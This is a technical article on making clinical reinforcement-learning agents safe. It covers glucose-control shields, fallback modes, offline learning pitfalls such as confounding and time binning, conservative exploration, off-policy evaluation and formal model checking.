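| PPO-Lag: time in range | 78.72% | 73.15% | 85.81% |
| PPO-Lag: low-glucose events | 13.33% | 3.47% | 4.04% |
| PPO-Lag: high-glucose events | 1.99% | 14.17% | 2.39% |
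| PPO-Lag: risk index | 5.49 | 9.35 | 3.90 |

In each column, the event rates and the time in range add up to only 91% to 95%, so the event rates are not shares of time. They can't be compared directly with the consensus limit of 4% of the time below 70.

Even the agents without a shield had some protection, because the simulator blocks any insulin dose when the sensor reads below 70. They still caused many episodes of low blood sugar, which suggests that waiting to block doses until glucose is that low is too late.

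The rule shield greatly reduced glucose lows but caused many more highs. Kwon and colleagues explain that its forced insulin corrections can overshoot and cause a low, and a forced meal then sends glucose back up. Other rules might not have this weakness. Unlike a real pump, this shield could not stop background insulin, so food was its main remedy for a low.

### How the predictive shield worked

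The predictive shield pairs each of the agent's most likely insulin doses with every possible meal size and forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. The forecaster is a neural network that learned several typical glucose responses from simulated data. It finds the mix of these responses that best fits the patient's recent history and uses that mix to predict future glucose.

The shield penalises any option whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180. It also discourages large doses when glucose is already in range. When glucose is below 60, it stops forecasting, blocks insulin and recommends food. Kwon and colleagues also turned the forecast off between 60 and 80, because small errors there made the shield recommend food repeatedly. The agent therefore makes its own decisions in part of the range where glucose is already low.

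The penalty makes a flagged option less likely but, unlike a true mask, doesn't rule it out. Kwon and colleagues subtract 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the option's probability, depending on the algorithm, and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to options that the shield flags and 10% to one that it doesn't. If the agent samples its action, it picks a flagged option about 6% of the time with a penalty of 5, and about once in 2,400 decisions with a penalty of 10.

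With this shield, time in range in type 1 diabetes rose by 5 percentage points for CPO and 7 for PPO-Lag. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, both gained 13 to 14 points. Without a pump, the gains were smaller for most algorithms, and glucose became more variable under three agents. In type 1, highs rose slightly under PPO-Lag, from 1.99% to 2.39%, although Kwon and colleagues write that the shield consistently reduced both lows and highs.

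The rule shield was better at preventing lows for both algorithms. The predictive shield does better on the risk index partly because of how the index weights highs. Readings of 70 and 180 both score 7.7 on the index, while 54 scores 18 and 250 scores 22. A clinician who considers a reading of 54 far more urgent than one of 250 might prefer the rule shield for CPO.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee. If the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high, any option with a forecast of at least 80 mg/dL keeps real glucose at 70 mg/dL or above. If the forecast meets that condition with 99% probability, the guarantee holds with the same probability. But that probability applies to each decision, and the agent makes 288 a day, so the guarantee could fail about three times a day.

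They chose the 10-point margin because it was about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4. In a separate test on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was about 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children, so the condition must often fail in this group. The shield still improved the agents' results, but the proof gives little assurance about any particular dose.

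The shield made the simulations run more than 30 times slower, but this matters little because decisions are five minutes apart. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still improved time in range by 4 points for CPO and 5 points for PPO-Lag, though Kwon and colleagues report the best of several penalty settings for each case.

### Harm that passes the check

A shield usually relies on the same sensor as the agent, so a faulty reading affects both. In a recall of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that they could read lower than the patient's actual glucose. By 7 January 2026, the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. With such a sensor, a rule shield could withhold insulin and recommend food to a patient whose glucose was already high. A second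 source of information, such as an occasional finger-prick test, would help catch the error.

Forecasts also fail when something happens that the model has no information about. Kwon and colleagues give unannounced meals and acute stress as examples. On a ward, a new infection could change a patient's response to insulin within hours.

A shield that only blocks actions also can't prevent harm caused by inaction. One of the comparison controllers in Liu and colleagues' study never let glucose fall below 70 mg/dL, so it would have passed any check for low glucose. But it kept patients in range only 15% of the time, with an average glucose of 212 mg/dL. An alarm agent that never sounds an alarm would pass every check on unnecessary alarms. Only a rule that requires action, such as a mandatory alarm or a maximum time without insulin, can prevent this kind of harm.

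A shield also cannot turn a bad policy into a good one. Kwon and colleagues' eighth agent kept blood glucose in range about 35% of the time in new patients with type 1 diabetes, with or without the predictive shield. The shield chooses among the actions the agent proposes, and this agent rarely proposed good ones.

### Training with the shield on

If the shield is on during training, the agent can make fewer dangerous mistakes while it learns, but it may never learn to avoid them itself. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* measured this in a two-player version of the game Snake, where the shield blocks moves likely to end in a collision. The table shows wins per 1,000 games.

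| How the agent trained | Tested without the shield | Tested with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 870 | 913 |
| With the shield | 698 | 906 |
| With the shield and a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance when the shield is on, but the agent that trained with the shield won far fewer games when it was off. The penalty helped, but the agent that trained without a shield was still better.

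Part of the explanation is what the training program records. Suppose the agent proposes 2 units of insulin, the shield gives none, and glucose stays normal. If the program records 2 units, the agent learns that 2 units was harmless. A deep Q-network can avoid this by storing the dose the patient actually received, because it can learn from actions it didn't choose. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), methods that learn only from the current policy's own actions have to store the proposal. Penalizing each blocked action then at least lets the agent learn that the proposal was bad.

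*Safety Filtering While Training* also points out that dependence on the shield does no harm if the shield stays on after deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a shield need not lower the best performance an agent can reach, though a shield that also blocks good actions can still lower that performance. If designers plan to remove the shield, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests applying it with a probability that falls as training goes on.

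The shield should stay on for an agent that doses patients. The designer should still test the agent in a simulator with the shield off, to learn what would happen if the shield failed. Counting how often the shield intervenes is also useful. Kwon and colleagues' predictive shield intervened in about 30% of decisions for most algorithms, so the agents depended on it heavily.

### When no action is known to be safe

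Sometimes every option fails the check, or the shield can't make a forecast at all. Kwon and colleagues' penalties have little effect when every option fails. If all the options under review get the same penalty, their probabilities relative to one another don't change, and some probability may even shift to doses that the shield never examined.

If the shield can still estimate risks, it can allow the action with the lowest risk. The Snake shield does this by judging each move against the safest one available, so at least one move is always allowed. Krasowski and colleagues describe another method, in which the shield approves an action only if it has also found a plan that leads from the resulting state to a safe one. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one.

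The fallback action must not depend on a sensor that has failed. Giving no drug is often the wrong fallback, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, and stopping a vasopressor suddenly can make blood pressure collapse.

Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes a fallback already in use on a commercial insulin pump. During the fallback, the pump ignores current sensor readings and delivers insulin at a constant rate based on the patient's past use. The triggers include five minutes without sensor data, a sensor suspected of reading low, a blood test that differs from the sensor by 35% or more, and four hours at the maximum delivery rate. If nobody resolves the problem within 90 minutes, the pump switches to manual mode.

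A constant rate is safe only for a while, so the design needs the time limit. Someone also has to notice the change. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust insulin, ventilation or blood pressure automatically, though it gives no specific advice on machine learning. According to RegDesk's summary, the guidance defines complacency as people watching a device less closely because they trust it. A nurse who has not had to adjust a patient's insulin for days may need several minutes to work out what the pump was doing and why it stopped.

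For a ward alarm agent, a reasonable fallback is to send the nurse a message that automatic monitoring has stopped, include the last valid readings, and return the patient to scheduled manual checks. The message should be urgent if those readings were abnormal. The ward needs enough staff to do the manual checks, because a network failure could trigger the fallback for every patient at once.

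## Learning without putting patients at risk

Even with a shield, an agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know. A deep Q-network that decides once a minute and explores by acting at random 5% of the time would take 72 random actions per patient per day. If it can wait, order a blood pressure reading or raise an alarm, about 24 of those actions would be alarms, compared with the one warning a day from the index that Peelen and colleagues tested. If it controls an insulin pump, the patient would get 72 random doses a day.

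Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, argue that such risks are unjustifiable outside a formal trial. There is also a mathematical objection, since most learning methods with guarantees try more or less everything and assume that later good decisions can make up for early bad ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that this assumption fails when a mistake is irreparable, and gives serious medical errors as an example.

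Designers can train the agent in a simulator, have it learn from old records, or let it depart from a trusted policy within strict limits. Many projects combine these methods.

### Practising on simulated patients

In a simulator, an agent can give a fatal dose, receive the penalty and start again. The best-established simulator is UVA/Padova, which has 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The FDA accepts it in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery.

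Glucose is unusually easy to simulate because a few equations describe most of the effects of insulin and food on it. For other conditions, researchers can train a simulator on patient records. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) compares simulated patient histories with 103,579 real ones and reports close agreement on how often major medical events occur. But those patients were under ordinary care, so the agreement is weak evidence about the effects of doses that clinicians never give, and a learning agent will try such doses. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one of them works well, the agent will learn to prefer it, much as it would exploit an error in the reward.

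*ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains an agent on simulated telehealth consultations, reports that its realism checks reduce the differences between simulated and real patients but don't eliminate them. *DiabAgent* (2026) proposes rebuilding the simulator for each person from their own glucose sensor and device records, and holding back some of those records to test the result.

### Why Q-learning goes wrong on old records

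Training an agent on old records exposes no patients to a new treatment. If the agent only raises alarms, and those alarms would not have changed the patient's course, the records may contain nearly everything it needs to learn. An agent that chooses doses has a harder task because the records include outcomes only for the doses clinicians gave.

Ordinary Q-learning handles this badly. At each recorded step it trains the network towards the target

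$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and the maximum covers every possible dose, including doses that clinicians almost never gave. Suppose three doses are all truly worth 5. Clinicians often gave two of them, so the network estimates those fairly well, at 4.9 and 5.1. The third appears only a few times, and its estimate happens to be 9. The maximum selects the 9, training passes the error back to earlier states, and the final policy recommends the rare dose. In a simulator, the agent would try the dose, find that it is worth about 5 and correct the estimate. With fixed records it never gets that chance.

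Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{records}}\,Q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the state, and the term after it is the average estimate for the doses clinicians gave. Training therefore lowers high estimates for doses that are rare in the records and raises estimates for common doses. In the example, the rare dose has 96% of the weight in the logarithm's gradient but might make up only 1% of the recorded doses, so the penalty lowers its estimate sharply.

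However, the penalty keeps lowering the rare dose's estimate past the right value, because that dose still has a third of the weight once all three estimates are near 5. A rare but excellent treatment may therefore look poor. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this excess pessimism by learning from several consecutive recorded steps at a time. Their method clearly beat earlier single-step methods on a standard benchmark.

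Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the agent's policy is very likely no higher than its true value. The proof requires that the records contain every action the policy might take. Its basic version also assumes a table of exact values instead of a neural network.

Implicit Q-learning, the method behind Liang and colleagues' sepsis agents, never asks for the value of an unrecorded dose. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a second network $V(s)$, which they fit to the values of recorded doses using a lopsided error:

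$$L = \bigl|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\bigr|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the penalty for an estimate that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose 90% of patients in a given condition got a dose worth 2 and 10% got a dose worth 6. The average is 2.4, but minimizing the lopsided error gives an estimate of 4 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 5.7 at $\tau = 0.99$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best dose that clinicians used.

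The policy then imitates the recorded decisions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $V = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the better dose gets a weight of 7.4 and the usual one 0.14, so the agent picks the better dose about 86% of the time. The agent can also combine good decisions from different patients' records into a course of treatment that no single patient received.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

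Both methods use recorded outcomes as they are. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible for a drug, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 4 of 100 (4%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Severe illness | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 124 of 500 (25%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

A drug can lower mortality among both mildly and severely ill patients even when those who receive it die twice as often, because doctors give it mostly to the sicker ones. An agent with an accurate measure of severity can avoid this confounding by comparing equally sick patients. But if a doctor chose the drug because the patient looked grey and nobody recorded that, the agent may learn to withhold a treatment that works. More records of the same kind won't fix this. Conservative Q-learning won't either, because it lowers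 the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, and clinicians often gave the drug and often withheld it.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a similar case, in which physicians adjust doses to each patient's sensitivity, but the data don't include that sensitivity. A method that used recorded proxies for sensitivity maintained its performance as the confounding grew stronger, while a standard method got worse. To use this method, a hospital would need to have recorded a suitable proxy.

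Confounding can also make an agent look better than the clinicians. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained agents on records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose among six drug strategies for preventing clots. The reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. A retrospective evaluation scored the agent 0.0101 higher than the physicians (p = 0.0002).

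Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and risk of deterioration from their condition before treatment, and rewarded the agent only for doing better than predicted. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. With disability after one year as the outcome, the same kind of adjustment reduced the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

As with potential-based shaping, subtracting a number fixed by the patient's initial condition doesn't affect how policies compare, so an accurate evaluation should barely have changed. The drop suggests that the evaluation had counted differences in severity as effects of treatment. In the three-month comparison, Rhee's adjusted reward also left out an extra penalty for death, which may explain part of the change. Even the original 0.0101 was only about 6% of the smallest clinically important difference.

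Rhee tried five families of algorithms, including conservative and implicit Q-learning, and found no good evidence that any of them improved on the physicians. However, the registry was a poor test of decisions over time because each patient had only two decision points, and 98% of the recorded features were the same at both.

### How time bins reverse cause and effect

Researchers can introduce further errors when they prepare the records. Staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most offline methods are designed for decisions at regular steps, so researchers usually group the data into equal time intervals. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data to a regular schedule. Only one explicitly modelled irregular timing. Three of the 50 had tested an agent in a prospective human trial.

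Suppose a nurse gets a glucose reading of 250 mg/dL at 14:10 and raises the insulin rate at 14:24. When the data are grouped into two-hour bins, the usual advice is to pair each dose with the average reading from the previous bin, so that the agent can't see the effects of a dose before choosing it. The dose for 14:00 to 16:00 is then paired with the readings from 12:00 to 14:00, when glucose was normal, and the reading of 250 goes into the next observation. As a result, the nurse appears to have raised the insulin rate for no reason, and glucose appears to have risen afterward.

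Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, using 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They paired high glucose readings with the insulin increases that followed, and low readings with the decreases that followed, which gave about 41,000 pairs. In over 70% of the pairs, the reading and the dose change fell into the same time bin, which reversed their apparent order. Staff typically responded within 8 to 14 minutes, so this happened even with one-hour bins, and wider bins made it worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate dose changes into one.

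Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial to see how much the distortion matters, using 30 virtual patients from UVA/Padova: 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. Each dose lasted a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. A competent but imperfect agent generated the records in place of a clinician. The researchers trained new agents on the unprocessed records and on versions resampled to 10 minutes, two hours and four hours, using conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and plain imitation. They repeated each training run 50 times.

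With unprocessed records, both forms of Q-learning clearly outperformed the stand-in clinician. Results worsened steadily as the time bins widened. With four-hour bins, every agent did worse than the clinician whose records it had learned from, and performance was up to 60% lower than with unprocessed records.

Resampling to 10 minutes avoided averaging but turned a dose held for an hour into six separate decisions. An agent trained this way learns to choose doses as if it could adjust them every 10 minutes, so it may choose one that is safe for 10 minutes but not for two hours.

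Retrospective evaluation estimates from old records how a policy would perform. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on unprocessed records, but when it used the same binned data, it failed to reveal the damage and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. A hospital that relied on binned data could therefore approve a human trial of an agent that is worse than its own staff.

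The remedy that Frost and colleagues propose is to keep the real decision times and train with a semi-Markov decision process, which allows the time between decisions to vary. The target becomes

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of time steps until the next decision and $r$ is the discounted sum of rewards up to then. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 10 minutes, the value at the next decision has a weight of 0.99 if that decision comes after 10 minutes and 0.89 if it comes after two hours.

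The size of the effect may differ on a real ward. In the simulated trial, the intervals between decisions did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas clinicians return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Real records also contain more measurements than the simulator provided, so binning might lose a smaller share of the information.

Sepsis research has mostly used four-hour time steps. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trace this practice to the original AI Clinician. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall, but the pattern changed when the researchers estimated clinicians' behaviour differently. Their evaluation was retrospective and used binned data at every step size, so it can't show how the policies would perform on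 patients.

### Exploring close to a trusted policy

An agent trained on simulated patients or old records may still need to learn while treating real patients. A constraint on the final policy doesn't protect the patients the agent treats while it is still learning. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes such constraints from conservative exploration, which limits the learning process itself.

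The usual form of conservative exploration compares the agent with a trusted baseline policy, such as the ward's current protocol. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why the agent cannot meet the ideal of never doing worse than the baseline at any moment. Once the agent tries something new, the patient may be in a state that the baseline would never have led to, and switching back to the baseline may not undo the harm.

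Early methods therefore set a minimum for the agent's running total of reward. Suppose this total must stay above 95% of the baseline's, and the baseline earns 1 point per patient. After treating 100 patients exactly as the baseline would, the agent has 100 points. It could then score zero on each of the next five patients, who gain nothing from the earlier patients' good care, and still meet the limit, because 95% of 105 is 99.75.

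*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a minimum expected reward for every episode. Its method, StepMix, blends the baseline with a more exploratory policy and uses a pessimistic estimate of expected reward to decide how much exploration to allow. A simplified version would pick one policy per patient. If the baseline's expected reward is 0.80, the minimum is 0.75 and the new policy's expected reward could be as low as 0.40, the agent may use the new policy for at most one patient in eight. That share can grow as data accumulate and the pessimistic estimate rises.

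The guarantee holds with high probability, but it assumes a limited number of states and actions and a baseline that performs better than the required minimum. If there is no known baseline, the agent needs enough records of safe care to learn one. The guarantee also assumes that every episode starts from the same state, which is impossible on a ward. Because the limit applies to the expected reward, an individual patient could still do very badly.

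Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a safety budget. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds the safety cost so far to a cautious forecast of the cost still to come if the trusted policy takes over after that action:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The trusted policy acts instead of the agent if the patient's minutes of low glucose so far, the minutes forecast after the proposed dose, and a margin for uncertainty add up to the budget $d$ or more. Suppose the budget is 30 minutes, the patient has already had 12, and the model forecasts 9 more. If the model has plenty of data on similar patients, the margin might be 6 minutes, which brings the total to 27, so the agent may give the dose. For an unfamiliar kind of patient, the margin might be 15 minutes, which brings the total to 36, so the trusted policy takes over.

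SOOPER uses the new data to improve its model and searches for better policies in simulation, with a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. A simulated episode ends wherever the trusted policy would take over, and the agent receives only a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. This favors policies that get more reward without the trusted policy having to take over. On a remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the trusted policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout training, but nobody has tested it on patients.

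The proof assumes that similar situations lead to similar outcomes, within known limits, and that the model's stated uncertainty covers its real errors. It also requires a trusted policy that stays within the budget under every model consistent with the initial data. The method resets the system after each episode, which is possible with a race car but not with a patient. As with StepMix, the budget applies to an average over possible outcomes.

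Ni and Kamgarpour first train the agent in simulators, where it may break the safety limits. The agent learns one cautious policy that is safe on every simulated task and a set of policies that each do well on some of those tasks. On the real task, it begins with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in the others, so that every policy it uses meets the limits with high probability. This guarantee depends on one policy being safe for every task. They tested the method only in a grid game.

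### Asking a clinician when unsure

If nobody has a policy that is safe everywhere, the agent can ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent with two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one. In the paper's method, the agent asks a mentor whenever the current state is too different from those it has seen, and the mentor demonstrates what to do.

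They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that what is right in one state is roughly right in similar ones. Patients can violate this assumption. For example, two patients with low blood pressure may have similar recorded vital signs even though one is bleeding and the other has heart failure.

Learning could also be extremely slow. If $n$ numbers describe the state, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. Real agents may learn faster than this worst case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

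*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) combines several of these ideas. The agent first learns from past records through batch-constrained Q-learning, an offline method that considers only actions clinicians were reasonably likely to take. Once the agent is running, a safety gate compares vital signs with fixed ranges, checks for drugs the patient shouldn't have, and switches to a conservative treatment if a check fails.

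Five Q-networks estimate the value of each treatment, and the agent picks the treatment with the highest average estimate. It asks an expert about a case if the standard deviation of the five estimates for any treatment exceeds about 20% of their average. For example, it would ask if the estimates were 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, but not if they were 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The expert's answers then become training data.

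Qin and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, with a simulated expert. The agent asked the expert about 13% of decisions, compared with 14% to 21% for four other methods tested the same way. All five methods had a perfect safety score, but the score only measures whether recommended actions passed the gate's own rules. Five networks trained on the same records can also make the same mistake, in which case the agent won't ask the expert.

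Another weakness is that the system collects uncertain cases and sends them to the expert in batches, so an answer may arrive too late for the patient whose case prompted the question. On a ward, the agent would have to ask immediately, then either wait or use a safe default until someone replies. It would also have to ask far less often, because at one decision a minute, a 13% query rate means 188 questions per patient per day.

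## Testing the agent before and after it reaches patients

An agent that has learned from records and simulators and passed every check its shield applies may still never have affected a real patient. Hospitals can test it in order of increasing cost and risk: on old records, on simulated patients, by formal verification where possible, silently on live data, under supervision, and finally in a randomised trial. Zhao arranges the evidence in a similar order and treats a high score on old records as an early result that can rule out bad policies but can't show that care would improve.

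### Replaying old records

If an agent's alarms would not have changed what happened to the patients, a simple first test is to run the agent over recorded readings and count missed events and false alarms, as Peelen and colleagues did with their two warning systems. The test records should come from a later period or another hospital. Zhao warns that a random split of one hospital's records hides the effects of changing practice.

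Dosing agents need off-policy evaluation, which uses records of the doses clinicians gave to try to estimate how the agent's policy would have performed. One method, importance sampling, relies on patients whose clinicians did what the agent would have done. Suppose 100 patients were in the same condition, clinicians gave 20 of them a vasopressor, and the agent would have given it to all 100. Each of the 20 then counts as five patients, and the other 80 are not counted. If 16 of the 20 survived, the estimated survival under the agent is 16 × 5 / 100 = 80%.

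Over a whole stay, the weights multiply. For $n$ recorded stays with returns $G_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's probability of choosing the recorded action and $b$ is the clinicians'. If the agent always picks a single action in each state, one disagreement anywhere in the stay makes the weight zero.

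This leaves very little data. If the agent and the clinicians agree on 80% of choices, and each choice is independent of the others, only $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of 20-step stays match throughout. Out of 1,000 stays, about 12 count, each with a weight of about 87. One more death among those 12 would lower estimated survival by almost 9 percentage points. For an agent that decides every minute, even with 99% agreement, only about one patient-day in two million would match throughout.

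The 12 stays may also have very unequal weights. Suppose that in one of them the agent's choice at one step was a dose clinicians gave only 5% of the time, instead of 80%. That stay then has 16 times the weight of each of the others. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision, and here it is 2.7. A common variant of the estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

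The probability that a clinician would choose each dose has to be estimated, because nobody records it. The weights are wrong when clinicians choose a dose for reasons missing from the record.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation can use stays that match the agent's choices only in part. It trains a network on every recorded step towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s',\pi(s')\bigr)$$

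This is like Q-learning, except that the target uses the action the agent would take next instead of the action with the highest estimate. Training therefore evaluates a fixed policy and doesn't search for a better one. When the estimates settle, the designer averages $Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the patients' starting states.

Suppose a patient received dose A and then dose B, but the agent would have chosen A and then C. Importance sampling discards the whole stay. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the first step and adds an estimate of C's value, based on other patients who received C in a similar condition. This estimate varies less from sample to sample, but it is unreliable if hardly anyone received C, because the network has little data to learn from.

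The 2021 paper *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* presented VentAI, an agent that chooses ventilator settings. From records alone, the paper estimated a return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for clinicians. But VentAI chose low breath volumes about three times as often as the clinicians did, which leaves fewer recorded patients to support its estimate. It also used four-hour steps, like those that made estimates far too optimistic in Frost and colleagues' simulated trial.

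Zhao recommends reporting several estimators with their effective sample sizes, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Agreement between the estimators provides only limited reassurance, because they can all share the same wrong assumption about what the records contain. A simple baseline may also be enough. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) reports that a decision tree, which clinicians can read, performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning on intensive care records.

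### Simulated patients and stress tests

A simulator lets the agent follow its own policy for a whole stay, which records can't do. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent on records and tests it on digital twins, which are computer models of patients. This separation is sensible because an agent's score in the simulator it was optimised on can't count as independent confirmation. The Nonalgorithmic commentary *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, cites a review that makes the same point.

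The designer should then try to make the agent fail. Zhao suggests varying the definition of the outcome, the mix of patients, the available staff, the way patients respond to treatment and the assumed amount of unrecorded confounding. For the ward patient with the chest patch, a stress test might freeze the saturation reading at 93% for an hour, swap two patients' data, delay every nurse's response by 20 minutes, or let three patients deteriorate at once. From these tests, the designer should learn the range of conditions in which the agent stays within its limits. If it does so with a 20-minute delay but not a 40-minute one, the hospital can compare those figures with nurses' response times on its own night shifts.

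Zhao also uses the distance between the agent's policy and past practice as a rough measure of how much of the agent remains untested, because a policy far from past practice soon leads to patients unlike any in the records.

### What a model checker can prove

A probabilistic model checker, such as the PRISM program that Haque and colleagues used, computes the exact probability of an outcome over all possible stays, whereas simulation tests only a sample. It requires a finite model of the patient. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied this method to ICU-Sepsis, a public model of sepsis built from about 17,000 patient records. The model sorts patients into 716 clinical states described by 47 measurements, plus a starting state, and offers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

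A toy model that Gross uses shows the calculation. From the first state, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7, from which the patient survives with probability 0.8. The chance of survival is

$$0.3+0.7\times 0.8 = 0.86$$

Treatment B leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so the chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. No policy in the toy model can do better than 0.86 or worse than 0.32. For ICU-Sepsis, the checker solves the same kind of equations for all 717 states:

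| Outcome in the model | Lowest under any policy | Highest under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without severe organ dysfunction | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |

"Severe" and "high" here mean the top quarter of values. These bounds are useful for catching errors. For example, a report of 95% survival for an agent in this model would have to be wrong. The checker also found that, under any policy, at least 5% of the model's patients die without ever reaching the top quarter of organ-failure scores, so an alarm set at that level would never sound for them.

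Gross then trained an agent and checked it. The agent first learned by copying the optimal policy that the checker had computed from the same model. During further training, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Once the policy is fixed, only one action is possible in each state, so the checker has far fewer transitions to process (35,045 instead of 112,821). The survival probability under the agent's policy was 87.51%, equal to the best possible in the model. This confirms that training worked as intended, but it provides no new evidence about how to treat sepsis. For this shield, "safe" meant achieving the best survival probability in the model, with no separate clinical limits.

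The total fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input to the agent's choices in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the agent learned to continue or adjust the last dose without responding much to the patient's condition, which could fail wherever past doses and condition are less closely linked than in the model. The agent may still have used the other 46 measurements, but a clinician would want to know that past fluid ranked first, and the survival figure doesn't show this.

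The proof is exact only for the model, which was estimated from limited data. The model has 716 × 25 = 17,900 combinations of state and treatment, more than the number of patients. Each patient contributed several decisions, but the estimates for many combinations must still depend on very few decisions. The records date from 2001 to 2012, when practice was different, and any confounding in them also affects the transition probabilities. COOL-MC also requires a limited set of doses and a policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent that uses hours of vital signs would need that history added to the state. Gross warns against using ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice.

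A ward could write its own limits as queries for a model checker. One of Gross's example queries is for the probability that the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

### How many events a test needs

Suppose an agent catches every one of $n$ real deteriorations in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$, and the events are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

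$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. The result is known as the rule of three. After 30 events without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 events, about 1%.

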